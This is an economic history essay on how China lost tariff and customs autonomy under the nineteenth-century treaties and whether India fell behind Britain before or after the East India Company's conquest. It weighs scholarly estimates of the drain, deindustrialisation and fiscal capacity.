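China's treaties gave most-favoured-nation treatment only to the foreign countries, whereas in modern trade agreements it is usually mutual. The United States and France signed treaties with China in 1844, and others followed. When China conceded something to one country, every other country with a most-favoured-nation clause could claim it too, so each could hold China to the worst terms it had accepted from anyone.

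The American treaty of 1844 allowed for revision after 12 years. The Treaty of Nanjing had no such provision, but in 1854 Britain claimed the same right through its most-favoured-nation clause, counting the 12 years from 1842. China's refusal to negotiate seriously was one of the grievances behind the Second Opium War. The right to run factories also spread through most-favoured-nation clauses. Japan won it first, and within a few years British, American and German companies were also operating cotton mills in Shanghai.

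The clause also made concessions hard to take back. *The Economic Consequences of the Opium War* (Keller and Shiue, 2021) counts 19 countries that eventually had extraterritorial rights in China. If 18 of them had agreed to a higher tariff and one had insisted on 5%, the rest could have claimed 5% as well. China therefore had to persuade all 19 to change the terms, although a single power had been enough to impose them.

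### The Customs Service and foreign debts

In 1853 rebels seized the Chinese part of Shanghai, and the customs office there stopped working. The following year, the consuls put foreign inspectors in charge of collecting the duties. This grew into the Chinese Maritime Customs Service, which spread to the other treaty ports after 1858. It formally belonged to the Qing government, but foreigners managed it, and most of them were British at first. Robert Hart, an Ulsterman, ran it from 1863 to 1911.

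The court in Beijing resented this loss of control but received more money. Under the old system, merchants bargained with local officials over duties, and the officials kept much of what they collected. A British consul estimated that Shanghai had lost at least a quarter of its tariff revenue in one year. Hart claimed that the old system had cost more to run than it brought in, while his own costs in Shanghai were about 2% of revenue. Hart was not a neutral judge, but Keller and Shiue agree that the court's net revenue rose substantially. The main losers were probably the local officials who had profited from the old system.

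Because customs revenue was reliable, China could also use it to secure its debts. Under the 1860 settlement, China handed over two-fifths of its customs receipts until it had paid the British and French indemnities. To pay Japan after 1895, it borrowed from Russian, French, British and German banks against its customs revenue, and had to promise not to change how the Service was run until it had repaid the loans. In 1898 China also promised that the head of the Service would be British for as long as Britain had the largest share of its foreign trade. To regain control of its customs, China would now have to pay off its debts or default on them.

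The existing customs revenue could not also secure the Boxer indemnity, so in 1902 the Maritime Customs took over nearby stations of the Native Customs, the Chinese-run authority that taxed trade in traditional vessels. Jin (2023), in *Circle of fortune*, counts 24 main stations and 120 substations, all within 50 li (about 25 kilometres) of a Maritime Customs station. Chinese officials kept the stations beyond that distance. At Santuao, on the Fujian coast, annual revenue rose from 11,000 taels before the takeover to 80,000 in 1906.

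Until 1911 the Service assessed the duties, but banks under Chinese officials held the money. When the Qing dynasty collapsed, the Service took charge of the money too. It paid foreign creditors first and released only the remainder to the Chinese government.

### What the Qing still controlled

The Qing government kept control of most of the country. It taxed land, salt and internal trade, appointed magistrates and governors, commanded its own armies and tried its own subjects almost everywhere outside the foreign settlements. In the 1870s its armies reconquered Xinjiang, a vast region in Central Asia, from a rebel state. It also opened some ports voluntarily, on terms that left Chinese officials with more power than they had in the ports opened by treaty.

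China could also still invest in rearming despite the treaties. From 1861 a group of officials led the Self-Strengthening Movement, a programme to build arsenals, shipyards and a modern navy with Western technology. *Military Investment and the Rise of Industrial Clusters* (2025) puts the resulting investment in defence at 3.5% of national income over more than thirty years. However, China lost much of the new navy in the war with Japan.

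By 1901, the Qing government had much less freedom to act than in 1842. Foreign troops were stationed near the capital, and the government had committed its most dependable source of revenue to repaying large debts. Still, no foreign power governed Chinese villages or collected the land tax.

### Did residents lose as well?

The Chinese state's losses did not always hurt people in China. Many Chinese property owners had foreigners register their land so that a Western court would hear any dispute. Keller and Shiue cite an estimate that about half of such cases involved no foreign interest. But a Chinese person with a complaint against a foreigner had to take it to that foreigner's consul.

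For a long time most Western historians thought the treaty ports were too small to have much effect either way. Rhoads Murphey compared them to a fly on an elephant. According to Keller and Shiue, the ports never accounted for more than a tenth of China's output.

Keller and Shiue tested this view with data from 1821 to 1899. Few records of interest rates survive, so they estimated them from grain prices. Someone who stores grain after the harvest has money tied up in it until the sale, so the price has to rise enough to cover both interest and storage:

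rise in grain price ≈ interest + storage costs

They then compared prefectures (administrative districts) that received a treaty port or a foreign consulate with those that did not:

effect = (change in affected prefectures) − (change in other prefectures)

This method is called difference-in-differences. It assumes that both groups would have changed in the same way if the foreigners had stayed away.

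Interest rates in affected prefectures fell by about 2.4 percentage points relative to others, at a time when the average rate was about 7.5%. The effect weakened with distance but was detectable up to 450 kilometres from a treaty port. On this estimate, foreign influence reached 87% of the prefectures in the sample. Places with more foreign banks or companies did not have lower rates, so Keller and Shiue attribute much of the effect to better security and more reliable courts. They describe this part of their analysis as exploratory.

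Before 1842, the places that later became treaty ports had interest rates similar to those in the other group, and their populations had grown slightly more slowly. This suggests that foreigners didn't simply choose places that were going to do well anyway. The results were also similar among the 59 prefectures that most resembled the foreigners' choices.

The effect on industry was also positive, but tiny in absolute terms. For a prefecture with no modern companies, the estimate implies about 0.14 more companies, or one for every seven such prefectures. In 1899 all of China had only 356 modern Chinese-owned companies. The estimated effect of nearby ports and consulates fell by almost half when Keller and Shiue accounted for Self-Strengthening projects. They interpret those projects as a response to the West, and so as one of the ways it influenced China, but one could equally call them the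 Qing government's own industrial policy.

The biggest limitation of this method is that it cannot detect harm that affected the whole country. If an indemnity raised taxes everywhere, or low tariffs deprived the government of money for railways, both groups of prefectures would suffer and the difference between them might not change. Average interest rates in the sample rose from about 6% to 9.5% over the century. Keller and Shiue say that their findings weaken the claim that the Opium War did China great economic harm. That seems too strong, because they show that places near the foreigners did better than places further away, which could be true even if China as a whole did worse.

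In earlier work, they simulated trade between 15 Chinese ports. Halving the barriers that distance created, roughly as steamships might have done, raised trade by 13% and made 13 of the ports better off. Shanghai lost 17% and Ningbo 31%, because competitors could now reach their customers more cheaply. Shanghai actually became China's richest commercial city, so the model must leave out much of what happened there. But it still illustrates how opening up trade can hurt some places even when most gain.

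Long-run studies also find benefits for the treaty ports. Jia (2014), in *The Legacies of Forced Freedom*, followed prefectures on the coast and the Yangtze from the mid-eighteenth century onward. The former treaty ports grew faster than their neighbours after China reopened its economy in the late 1970s. Jia's data on migration and on growth in different sectors provide only tentative evidence of why.

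Jin used the 25-kilometre rule of 1902 to separate the effect of the customs administration from that of the ports. Counties where the Maritime Customs had taken over a Chinese station were 48% brighter at night in satellite images from 2000 to 2010 than other counties nearby, and their businesses and officials appeared less corrupt. Jin argues that honest administration left behind a lasting culture of honesty. That is possible, but it is hard to be confident that the customs stations caused the difference, because only about 16 of the 116 counties in the sample had one, and a war, a revolution and decades of central planning came between the takeovers and the satellite images.

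### The case that the treaties held China back

The standard account in China is that the Opium War began a "century of humiliation" that left the country poor and weak. The sociologist Frances Moulder gave a scholarly version in *Japan, China and the Modern World Economy* (1977). She argued that foreign pressure weakened the Chinese state and kept it from leading industrialisation, while Japan had more freedom to develop.

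The tariff is probably the best evidence for this view. The United States protected its manufacturers in the late nineteenth century with average duties of more than 40% on taxable imports. China could not have done the same, and it also lost the revenue that higher duties would have raised. Internal taxes made this worse, because Chinese goods were taxed at one barrier after another, while a single payment could exempt foreign goods.

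But the Qing might not have used higher tariffs well. They had shown little interest in protecting industry before 1842, and a government that struggled to collect a 5% tariff honestly might have struggled even more with a 40% one. Chinese cotton mills also multiplied in the early twentieth century despite the low tariff. The treaty limits would have hurt a more capable government more, because it would have spent the extra revenue better.

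China paid roughly 20 million taels a year towards the Boxer indemnity in the 1900s. This was well under 1% of national income on the usual estimates, but it equalled around a fifth of the central government's recorded revenue in the 1890s. An average household would barely have noticed its share, while the government lost money it could have spent on schools, railways or a navy.

Keller and Shiue acknowledge in *Modernisation And China's 'Century Of Humiliation'* that economists and historians have not agreed on whether Western intervention harmed China's economy. People near the treaty ports probably gained from foreign trade and institutions, but the state clearly lost revenue and freedom of action. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how the whole country would have developed without the treaties.

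### How much was due to internal causes?

Besides the long fall in output per person, China had other serious problems that foreigners did not cause. The state taxed lightly and had few officials for a country of nearly 400 million people. The White Lotus rebellion in central China (1796–1804) had already drained the treasury.

The Taiping war of 1850–64 was far more destructive than either Opium War. The rebels held Nanjing for eleven years and devastated the wealthy lower Yangtze. The Qing survived by letting provincial leaders raise their own armies and pay for them with new taxes on internal trade. Afterwards the provinces kept much of that money and power, which left Beijing less able to organise a national army or an industrialisation programme.

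The civil war also made foreign control easier to impose. The disorder in Shanghai gave the consuls their reason to take over the customs, and the Qing were already fighting for survival when Britain and France attacked in 1856–60. In 1861 Prince Gong, who had negotiated with the British and French in Beijing, told the court that the rebels were a disease of the vital organs and Britain only an affliction of the limbs. So the court accepted the treaties and concentrated on the rebels. Britain and France then helped to defeat the Taiping, because their treaty rights were worth little without a Chinese government to honour them.

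China's defeat in 1842 also helped cause the Taiping Rebellion. Trade then moved from Canton to Shanghai, which put porters and boatmen out of work in the south, where the Taiping movement began. The defeat had also damaged the dynasty's prestige. Historians disagree about how much either contributed, and the rebellion also had religious and ethnic causes.

China first lost control of its tariffs and courts through treaties it accepted eight years before the Taiping war began, so the war cannot explain that initial loss. It does help to explain why the losses grew so much by 1860 and why the government was slow to recover. When Japan defeated China in 1895, the rebellion had been over for thirty years. In that time the Qing had bought ships and built arsenals, but they had not built a tax system or an army that could match Japan's.

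## Did India fall behind before or after it was conquered?

India's total output fell below Britain's only after the East India Company had conquered it. Its output per person was probably already lower before the conquest began, although some historians dispute that. The order matters because, in the argument from this precedent, a society first becomes a small part of the whole economy and then loses its autonomy.

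### Conquest and industry side by side

| Year | In India | In Britain |
|---|---|---|
| 1757 | The Company defeats the ruler of Bengal at Plassey | Spinners and weavers work by hand, mostly at home |
| 1765 | The Mughal emperor grants the Company the right to collect Bengal's revenue | James Hargreaves is developing the spinning jenny |
| 1799 | The Company and its allies defeat Mysore | Steam engines supply about a fifth of industrial power |
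| 1818 | The Company defeats the Marathas | Mills spin most yarn, but most weavers still use handlooms |
| 1849 | The Company annexes Punjab | About 6,000 miles of railway are open |
| 1858 | The Crown takes over from the Company | Total output is still smaller than India's |

Factories changed cotton first, and around 1770 cotton contributed less than 1% of Britain's national income. Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley estimated that total output grew by about 0.6% a year from 1760 to 1780, 1.4% from 1780 to 1801, and 1.9% from 1801 to 1831. So when the Company took over Bengal's taxes, Britain's economy was growing about as fast as its population.

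By 1818 the Company ruled or dominated almost the whole subcontinent apart from Punjab and Sindh in the north-west. On Maddison's figures, Britain's total output was about a third of India's at that time, and about half when the Company annexed Punjab.

Industry may well have helped with the last steps of the conquest. When much of the Company's Bengal army mutinied in 1857, the British had telegraph lines in India and steamships to bring reinforcements. But the Company had used muskets, sailing ships and bullocks to win the wars that decided who would rule most of India.

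### How a trading company did it

After the Mughal emperor Aurangzeb died in 1707, the governors of Bengal, Awadh and Hyderabad stayed loyal to his successors in name but ruled independently. Elsewhere, military commanders founded their own states. The strongest were the Maratha confederacy in western India, whose chief minister, the Peshwa, ruled from Poona, and Mysore in the south, where a general named Haidar Ali took power in 1761. These states fought one another and demanded protection money from richer neighbours. In 1761 an Afghan-led coalition routed the Marathas at Panipat, near Delhi, which weakened the Company's most dangerous future rival.

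At Plassey the Company had about 3,000 soldiers, most of them Indian, and the ruler of Bengal had about 50,000. The Company's commander, Robert Clive, had already made a deal with Mir Jafar, one of the ruler's generals, to put him on the throne. Bengal's leading bankers, the Jagat Seths, backed the plot. Most of the ruler's army never fought, and the Indian historian K. M. Panikkar later called Plassey a transaction rather than a battle.

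Before the grant of 1765, the Company paid for Indian cloth mostly with silver shipped from Europe. The grant let it use Bengal's taxes, most of which it soon spent on war and administration. *Rethinking the Origins of British India* (Roy, 2010) estimates that the Company's territories yielded about £3 million a year in the mid-1760s, less than the £4 million that the Peshwa collected. By 1818 the Company was collecting £13 million and the Peshwa £1.6 million.

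The Company also borrowed heavily, mainly from Indians. Its debt rose from 120% of a year's revenue in 1793 to more than 300% in 1809. According to Roy, it raised 90% of its war finance in India, although credit in England cost about half as much. The Marathas borrowed in the same money market but found it harder to service their debts. In the 1760s the Peshwa spent about a third of his net income on debt service. The Company's debt service fell from nearly 20% of revenue to 12% in the decade of its last Maratha war.

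With this money the Company built a standing army of 153,000 by 1808, mostly Indian soldiers under a small number of British officers. European weapons and drill gave it only a modest advantage, because Indian rulers also hired European officers, and several cast their own cannon under European supervision. The Company's main advantage was probably that it could keep regular soldiers and pay them reliably. In Madras it offered half-pay pensions after 22 years of service. When Haidar Ali was short of money, he paid his cavalry for fewer days and expected them to make up the difference by plunder.

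Geography helped the Company, as Bengal yielded £52 of revenue per square mile in 1795, compared with £33 in the Peshwa's lands and £14 in Mysore after its defeat. But Bengal's previous rulers had held the same fertile land and lost, so Roy gives institutions part of the credit. Indian rulers kept their commanders loyal by granting them the right to collect taxes, so a long war left the ruler with less income. The Company instead gave Bengal's landlords secure ownership in return for punctual tax payments. From 1793 it fixed the tax permanently and auctioned the estates of those who fell behind.

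The Company also gained control by providing military protection. Awadh hired Company troops for its defence, and between 1784 and 1792 they cost about 74% of its revenue. This left its ruler unable to afford his own army, and in 1856 the Company annexed what was left of the state.

Accounts from the Indian states are scarce, and some of Roy's figures for them are little better than guesses made at the time. But the contrast between the Company's growing revenue and its rivals' shrinking revenue is too large for such errors to reverse. The evidence suggests that Indian taxpayers, lenders and soldiers supplied most of what the Company needed to conquer India.

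Britain did help the Company conquer India. The Royal Navy kept France from reinforcing its Indian allies, and in 1773 Parliament lent the Company £1.4 million when it was close to bankruptcy. Britain gave this help as a rich commercial state that had not yet industrialised. It also had little plan for conquest, since for some thirty years after Plassey most British politicians thought conquest was bad business for a trading company.

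### Was India already poorer?

India's GDP per person may have fallen behind Britain's well before the conquest began in 1757. Broadberry, Custodis and Gupta argue in *India and the great divergence* that the gap was already widening while the Mughals were still powerful and the East India Company was buying Indian goods through a few coastal trading posts.

These estimates have changed a good deal. *Indian GDP, 1600-1871* (Broadberry and Gupta, 2010), a preliminary version, put India at more than 80% of Britain's level as late as 1650. The later article puts it at just over 60% in 1600.

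In *Why Europe Grew Rich and Asia Did Not*, Parthasarathi argues that the advanced regions of Europe and Asia were more alike than different in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. He had earlier compared what workers' wages would buy and concluded that labourers in southern India lived about as well as those in southern England. Their money wages were low, but so was the price of grain. If he is right, India fell behind after the conquest on both measures.

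Parthasarathi and Broadberry's team could each be partly right. Much of Parthasarathi's evidence concerns weavers who supplied an export trade, and they may have lived well in regions where the average farmer did not. It seems more likely than not that India as a whole fell behind before it was conquered. The question is still open for its most advanced regions because historians have not yet worked through many of the relevant records.

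### The drain

Many Indian writers have argued that conquest caused the slow growth. The best-known version of this argument began with Dadabhai Naoroji, a Bombay merchant and politician who later sat in the British Parliament. In 1867 he claimed that almost a quarter of the revenue raised in India went to Britain. He called this a "drain" and blamed it for Indian poverty.

The usual way to estimate it starts from foreign trade. If a country exports more than it imports, foreigners normally owe it the difference. India exported more than it imported for most of the colonial period but built up few claims on foreigners, so writers in Naoroji's tradition count the surplus as the drain:

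drain = exports − imports

The way goods left India without an equivalent return changed over time. In its early years in Bengal, the Company bought cloth with local taxes and sold it in Europe. Later, British importers paid pounds in London for "council bills", drafts that Indian exporters could cash for rupees in India. The government in London could spend the pounds on its Indian obligations, known as the home charges, which included pensions for British officials, interest on India's debt and some military costs.

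*India's De-Industrialization Under British Rule* (Clingingsmith and Williamson, 2004) reproduces Javier Cuenca Esteban's estimates of the net transfer from India to Britain for 1772–1820. The transfer was about £403,000 a year in 1772–75 and peaked at £1,014,000 in 1784–92, equivalent to less than 2% of British industrial output. It then fell, and in two of the later periods the net flow was slightly towards India.

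Roy, in *Did the British loot India?*, estimates a much smaller sum for the early years, about £28,000 a year from Bengal. He counts only the profit that the Company sent home, reasoning that it had paid the weavers for their cloth. This seems too narrow, because the Company paid the weavers with taxes taken from other Bengalis. Bengal as a whole therefore gave up the cloth and got no goods from abroad in exchange. But Roy puts India's annual income at nearly £150 million, so even Cuenca Esteban's peak figure would be only about 0.7% of it.

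For the later period, Roy points out that a council bill was an ordinary means of sending money abroad and took nothing from the exporter. He is right, but this doesn't show whether the home charges bought India anything worth having. Borrowing was cheaper in London than in India. The high salaries paid to British officers for jobs that Indians would have done for less are harder to defend. Until 1923, Indian taxpayers also paid much of the cost of imperial wars elsewhere. Roy says the home charges rarely exceeded 1% of India's national income.

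The economist Utsa Patnaik has produced a vastly larger total, about $45 trillion in 2018 dollars, which Srikanth (2022), in *How Much Did British Colonization Cost India?*, says some readers praised and others called ludicrous. Patnaik divides 1765–1938 into four periods, adds up the export surplus in each, and charges interest at 5% a year from the middle of the period to the present:

total = sum of (drain in each period × 1.05ⁿ)

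Here n is the number of years from the middle of the period to the present. Most of the total comes from the interest. A pound taken in 1800 becomes about £38,000 by 2016 at 5%, but only about £590 at 3%. The charity Oxfam's more recent version covers a shorter period, 1765 to 1900, but comes to $65 trillion (Roy 2025, *The Raj extracted $65 trillion from us*). At 5%, interest alone increases any such total by a third every six years.

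Compounding at 5% is a reasonable way to calculate what Britain would owe if the transfers had been loans, and Patnaik can fairly say that many Indian borrowers paid more than 5%. But using it to measure India's lost output assumes that Indians would have invested all the money at 5% and reinvested every return for two centuries, which no large economy has done. The result is also more than fifteen times Britain's output in 2018, which is a reason to doubt that it measures what Britain gained and kept.

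Roy does not discuss the compounding, but he disputes the assumption that money kept in India would automatically have been invested. Indian princes kept ruling a large part of the country under British supervision, and he sees no sign that they invested more productively than the British did. Lakshmi Iyer's *Direct versus Indirect Colonial Rule in India* (2010) complicates this by comparing areas that the British annexed because a prince happened to die without an heir with areas where princes continued to rule. After independence, the annexed areas had fewer schools, health centres and roads.

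Maddison's estimate from 1971 offers a better way to judge the damage. He put the drain at about 1.5% of national income between the world wars, when net investment was about 5%. Suppose that India had kept all of it and invested all of it, and that each extra rupee of yearly output required three rupees of capital. Growth would then have been higher by

1.5% ÷ 3 = 0.5 percentage points a year

That would have been a large gain for India, whose output grew by about 0.7% a year between 1820 and 1950. Output outside India and China grew by 2.0% a year over the same period, so even on these generous assumptions the drain accounts for little more than a third of the difference.

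Patnaik and Patnaik (2021), in *The Drain of Wealth*, also claim that colonial transfers substantially helped Europe to industrialise. Roy replies that historians have well over a dozen competing explanations for the Industrial Revolution, and that colonial transfers are not a serious contender. The transfers were small relative to British industrial output, which supports his view.

### What happened to Indian cloth

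India lost its textile exports, and later most of its home textile market, between about 1750 and 1880. *Globalization and the Great Divergence* (Williamson 2008) estimates that in 1800 India's net textile exports equalled 6% to 7% of its home market. Imports supplied 5% of that market by 1833 and around 60% by 1877.

British machines are the obvious explanation for the later part of this decline. In a column for Ideas for India, Bishnupriya Gupta writes that an Indian worker needed 10,000 hours to spin 100 pounds of cotton. A worker needed 2,000 hours with Samuel Crompton's mule of 1780 and 125 with the automatic mule of 1825. British wages were about five times Indian wages, so Crompton's mule only brought the labour cost of British yarn down to India's level. The automatic mule cut it to a sixteenth of that level.

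Clingingsmith and Williamson argue that India's cloth industry began to decline before British factories could have caused it. They think the Mughal collapse made farming less productive. War drew men and bullocks off the land, and tax collectors took half the crop or more, so peasants had little reason to invest. Grain prices rose, employers had to pay workers more, and Indian cloth lost its advantage abroad.

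In his later paper Williamson adds drought to the story and sets it out in a simple model. Workers live close to subsistence, so money wages follow the price of grain. Employment in textiles is

L = (p × T / w)^(1 / (1 − γ))

where L is the number of workers, p the price of cloth, T productivity, w the money wage, and γ a number between 0 and 1 that governs how quickly extra workers become less useful. If productivity does not change, employment depends on w / p, the wage measured in cloth. With γ at 0.5, a 1% rise in w / p cuts employment by about 2%.

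Indian producers were hurt by both rising wages and falling cloth prices. Wages measured in cloth almost tripled between 1765 and 1810, mostly because soaring grain prices pushed up wages. Drought years went from about one in six between 1650 and 1774 to four in ten between 1785 and 1825. Wages measured in cloth roughly tripled again by 1850, mostly because British factories made cloth cheaper. An index of Indian wages relative to English wages, both measured in cloth, rose from 79 in 1760 to 181 in 1810 and 492 in 1845.

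The earlier half of this account is weaker. Williamson describes his wage data as sparse, and India's cloth exports grew in the last decades of the eighteenth century. He attributes that growth to Company employees who bought cloth as a way of sending their fortunes home. Broadberry and colleagues date the absolute fall in industrial output to the first three decades of the nineteenth century. That timing fits competition from machines better.

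Calling the early causes "Mughal collapse" also understates the Company's role. It was one of the main combatants in the wars of 1765–1818, and Williamson sees no reason to think its tax demands were lighter than those of the rulers it replaced. Some of what he counts as a domestic problem was therefore part of the conquest.

Women bore much of the harm from India's loss of industry. Amiya Bagchi compared an East India Company survey of part of Bihar in 1809–13 with the census of 1901 and found that the share of people who depended on industry had dropped from over 21% to under 9%. Most of the lost work was hand spinning, which women did part-time at home. The loss mattered less for the economy as a whole. Gupta points out in her Ideas for India column that industrial exports never exceeded 5% of India's output, and cheaper cloth benefited everyone who bought it.

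### Tariffs, railways and public spending

Britain protected its textile producers when they needed it. Between 1701 and 1722 Parliament shut most Indian cotton cloth out of the British market, and in 1813 Indian calicoes still faced a duty of more than 70%. Parthasarathi gives such policies a large role in explaining the divergence. New Books Network's introduction to an interview with him, *Why Europe Grew Rich and Asia Did Not*, summarises his argument: British merchants were losing to Indian cotton and could not make it the Indian way, so they had to find a more efficient method, with some help from the state. Indian rulers had felt no such pressure because Indian producers had been winning.

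When British cloth began to compete with India's, India had no government that would respond as Parliament had. Its tariffs averaged 3% in 1885, while those in Latin America and the United States averaged about 30%, according to Clingingsmith and Williamson. In 1896 the colonial government put a 3.5% tariff on imported cotton cloth to raise revenue. Lancashire's manufacturers objected, so it taxed cloth from India's own mills at the same rate. London allowed India more say over its tariffs after the First World War, and by 1933 the tariff was 25% on British cloth and 75% on Japanese cloth.

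A 30% tariff probably could not have saved hand spinners from machines that cut labour costs by more than nine-tenths. It might have brought forward India's own cotton mills, which Indian merchants began to build in the 1850s and which won back part of the home market even without protection. Williamson finds that Mexico, which set its own tariffs, lost only 15 percentage points of its home textile market to imports during the nineteenth century, while India lost about 68 and the Ottoman Empire about 73. The Ottoman Empire was never a British colony, but treaties kept its tariffs low. Control over tariffs may therefore have mattered more than formal independence, although Mexico also faced a milder shift in world prices.

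Railways were the largest colonial investment. India had about 25,000 miles of track by 1900. British companies built much of it, and the government guaranteed them a return, usually 5%, out of Indian taxes. Dave Donaldson's *Railroads of the Raj* (2018) estimates that the arrival of a railway raised real farm income in a district by about 16%, because farmers could trade more, while doing little to raise the yield of the land.

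Roy thinks poor farmland and a small state explain more of India's slow growth than tariffs or the drain. In *How British Rule Changed the Indian Economy* (2019), he argues that trade and industry did fairly well under the Raj, but most people farmed land with low yields, and a government short of money did little to raise them. Tax figures support his point about the government. In 1853 the Company collected about £0.25 per head in Bengal, while the British government collected roughly £2 per head at home.

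Growth rates also suggest that farming held India back. Between 1900 and 1946, output per worker grew by 1.4% a year in Indian industry and not at all in agriculture, which employed most of the workforce. Gupta agrees with Roy that this stagnation did more harm than the loss of the textile trade, but in her Ideas for India column she puts more of the blame on policy. From 1895 to 1935, the government spent 15% to 25% of its budget on railways and 3% to 5% on irrigation, although both brought similar returns. Only a fifth of the cultivated land had irrigation in 1935, and 17% of Indians could read at independence.

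Gupta's numbers make it difficult to treat low farm productivity as an explanation separate from colonial rule. Britain did not determine India's climate or soil, but colonial officials chose how to divide the budget, and they did not answer to Indian farmers. An independent India might have chosen no better, since the Mughals' successors spent most of their revenue on armies, and nobody knows whether one of them would eventually have built canals and schools. We can say with confidence only that British rule failed to correct the slow growth and probably made it somewhat worse.

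### Which came first?

Britain conquered India before overtaking it economically, at least by share of world output. This contradicts the premise that a society is outgrown before it is subordinated. The East India Company dominated most of the subcontinent by 1818, more than fifty years before Britain's total output passed India's. India's share of world output was already falling by 1818, but Britain's economy was far too small for its growth to explain the conquest.

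If Broadberry and his colleagues are right, Britain was richer per head than India before Plassey, and that wealth helped pay for the navy on which the Company relied. But this supports only a weaker form of the premise, because a moderate lead in income per head, built up over more than a century, is quite different from one economy dwarfing another. The lead also cannot explain why the Company prevailed inside India, where its rivals borrowed from the same lenders and recruited from the same population.

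India's subordination came before the growth gap widened, so the gap more plausibly helps explain why it lasted than why it began. Industrial Britain wanted to sell cloth, which gave it a reason to keep Indian tariffs low, and steamships and telegraphs made a distant colony easier to hold. Low tariffs and neglected farms then probably slowed India's growth further.

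## Why did the size of their economies not protect them?

When China signed the Treaty of Nanjing in 1842, it had the world's largest economy on Maddison's figures, with more than four times Britain's output. Size did not protect it, partly because poor people consume most of what they produce. The Qing government also collected very little of the surplus, and British ships could by then reach places that European fleets had never reached.

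### Gross and net resources

Beckley (2018), in *The Power of Nations*, argues that scholars overrate the power of poor, populous countries because they count gross resources, meaning everything a country produces. He thinks they should count net resources, meaning what remains after a country has fed, policed and protected its own people. Suppose a peasant family grows a tonne of rice and eats 900 kilograms of it. The whole tonne counts towards GDP, but a government can take at most 100 kilograms without leaving the family hungry. A hundred million such families make up a huge economy with only a small surplus for war, investment and government.

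Nobody has accounts of net resources going back two centuries, so Beckley uses a stand-in:

index = total output × output per person

Total output represents scale and output per person represents efficiency. ISSF's *Roundtable 11-11 on Unrivaled*, a scholarly discussion of Beckley's next book, describes output per person as his proxy for military efficiency. The index equals total output squared divided by population, so if two countries produce the same amount and one has twice as many people, the more populous one scores half as much.

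Beckley reports that this index predicts the outcomes of disputes and wars involving great powers over the past 200 years more accurately than gross measures do. When he reran analyses from recent articles in leading journals, his index also fitted the data better in most of them. These results are decent evidence that output per person matters in war, but weaker evidence that surplus is the reason, because rich countries also tend to have better-educated soldiers and steadier governments.

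Anders, Markowitz and Fariss (2020), in *Bread Before Guns or Butter*, deduct the cost of subsistence directly:

surplus domestic product = total output − (subsistence cost per person × population)

The result is a sum of money that a government could in principle spend on arms, so it is easier to interpret than Beckley's index. But calculating it requires someone to decide what subsistence costs.

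The table below applies both measures to Britain and China, in Maddison's 1990 dollars. Britain's 1840 figures are interpolated between his estimates for 1820 and 1870, using a steady growth rate. China's are based on 400 million people producing $600 each, because most of the fall in its output by 1870 probably happened during the Taiping war. Maddison treated about $400 a year as bare subsistence, and the last row uses $500 instead.

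| Measure | China, 1840 | Britain, 1840 | China, 1870 | Britain, 1870 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total output ($ billion) | 240 | 54 | 190 | 100 |
| Output per person ($) | 600 | 2,190 | 530 | 3,190 |
| Beckley's index (China in 1840 = 100) | 100 | 82 | 70 | 222 |
| Surplus, subsistence at $400 ($ billion) | 80 | 44 | 47 | 88 |
| Surplus, subsistence at $500 ($ billion) | 40 | 42 | 11 | 84 |

In 1840 China's total output was more than four times Britain's, but its lead on Beckley's index was only about 1.2 to one. By 1870 Britain led by more than three to one on the index, although it still produced only about half as much as China. The surplus measure gives similar results, but they depend heavily on the assumed cost of subsistence. Raising that cost from $400 to $500 halves China's surplus in 1840 and barely changes Britain's.

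The underlying figures are too rough to establish which country was ahead in 1840. In *Unfolding the Turbulent Century*, Ma and de Jong (2016) present what they describe as the first GDP series for the late Qing, starting in 1840, so Maddison had little data to work from. Beckley's index also magnifies errors because it squares total output, so a 10% overestimate of China's output makes China's index about 20% too high.

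Even if Britain and China were roughly equal, that would not explain why Britain won so easily with a small force sent from the other side of the world. The index is even worse at explaining China's defeat by Japan in 1895. On Maddison's figures for 1890, Japan had about a fifth of China's output and not quite twice its output per person, so China's score on the index was nearly three times Japan's. A surplus is only what a government could take, so explaining these wars also requires knowing how much each government did take and what it bought with it.

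### What the two governments collected

Fiscal capacity is the revenue a state can raise and spend, as distinct from the size of its economy. *From Divergence to Convergence* (Brandt, Ma and Rawski, 2014) compares the yearly revenue of the Qing central government with that of several European states. Its figures for China and England follow.

| Measure | Country | 1700–49 | 1750–99 | 1800–49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
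| Total revenue (tons of silver) | China | 1,304 | 1,229 | 1,367 |
| | England | 632 | 1,370 | 6,156 |
| Revenue per person (grams of silver) | China | 7.2 | 4.2 | 3.4 |
| | England | 93.5 | 158.4 | 303.8 |
| Revenue per person (days of unskilled wages) | China | 2.3 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| | England | 8.9 | 12.6 | 17.2 |

In the second half of the eighteenth century, the British government was already collecting more silver than the Qing government, although Britain's population was a tiny fraction of China's. In the first half of the nineteenth century, it collected four and a half times as much in total and about 89 times as much per person.

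The comparison in silver overstates the difference in the burden on taxpayers, because English wages were much higher. An unskilled worker in England had to work 14 times as many days as one in China to earn the average tax payment in each country. At local wages, the Qing could have used their total revenue to hire about 490 million days of unskilled labour a year, compared with about 350 million for the British government, and they did put far more soldiers in the field in 1839–42. But they had much less than Britain to spend on goods that low Chinese wages did not make cheaper, such as foreign cannon or an iron steamship.

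Official revenue also understates what Chinese people paid. Magistrates could not run their offices on the money Beijing left them, so they charged unofficial fees and surcharges. Brandt and colleagues cite an estimate that officials below the provincial level took in about 60 million taels this way in the 1880s, when the central government recorded revenue of 80 million. Some of this money paid for clerks and guards and some made officials rich, but the central government could not spend it on a navy.

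### Why the Qing taxed so lightly

Earlier Chinese dynasties had taxed far more than the Qing. Measured in rice, the tax burden per person in 1776 was about 15% of its level in 1085, under the Song, though the Song figure is uncertain. The economic historian Debin Ma, interviewed in On Humans' *The Eastern Path to Modernity*, puts Song taxes at 12% to 15% of GDP at their height. Brandt and colleagues put Qing taxes well below 5%. Yet even with heavy taxation, the Song lost northern China to invaders in 1127 and the rest to the Mongols by 1279.

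Brandt and colleagues explain low Qing taxes through the choices the emperor faced. Land taxes supplied most of the revenue, 73.5% in 1753. To collect more, the emperor could raise the rate or employ more tax collectors. A higher rate increased the risk of rebellion, one of the greatest dangers to any dynasty. More collectors meant more wages and more people with a chance to steal. Economists call the losses that arise when a ruler's agents serve themselves "agency costs". These were high in China because supervision was slow; the journey from Beijing to Canton took 90 days.

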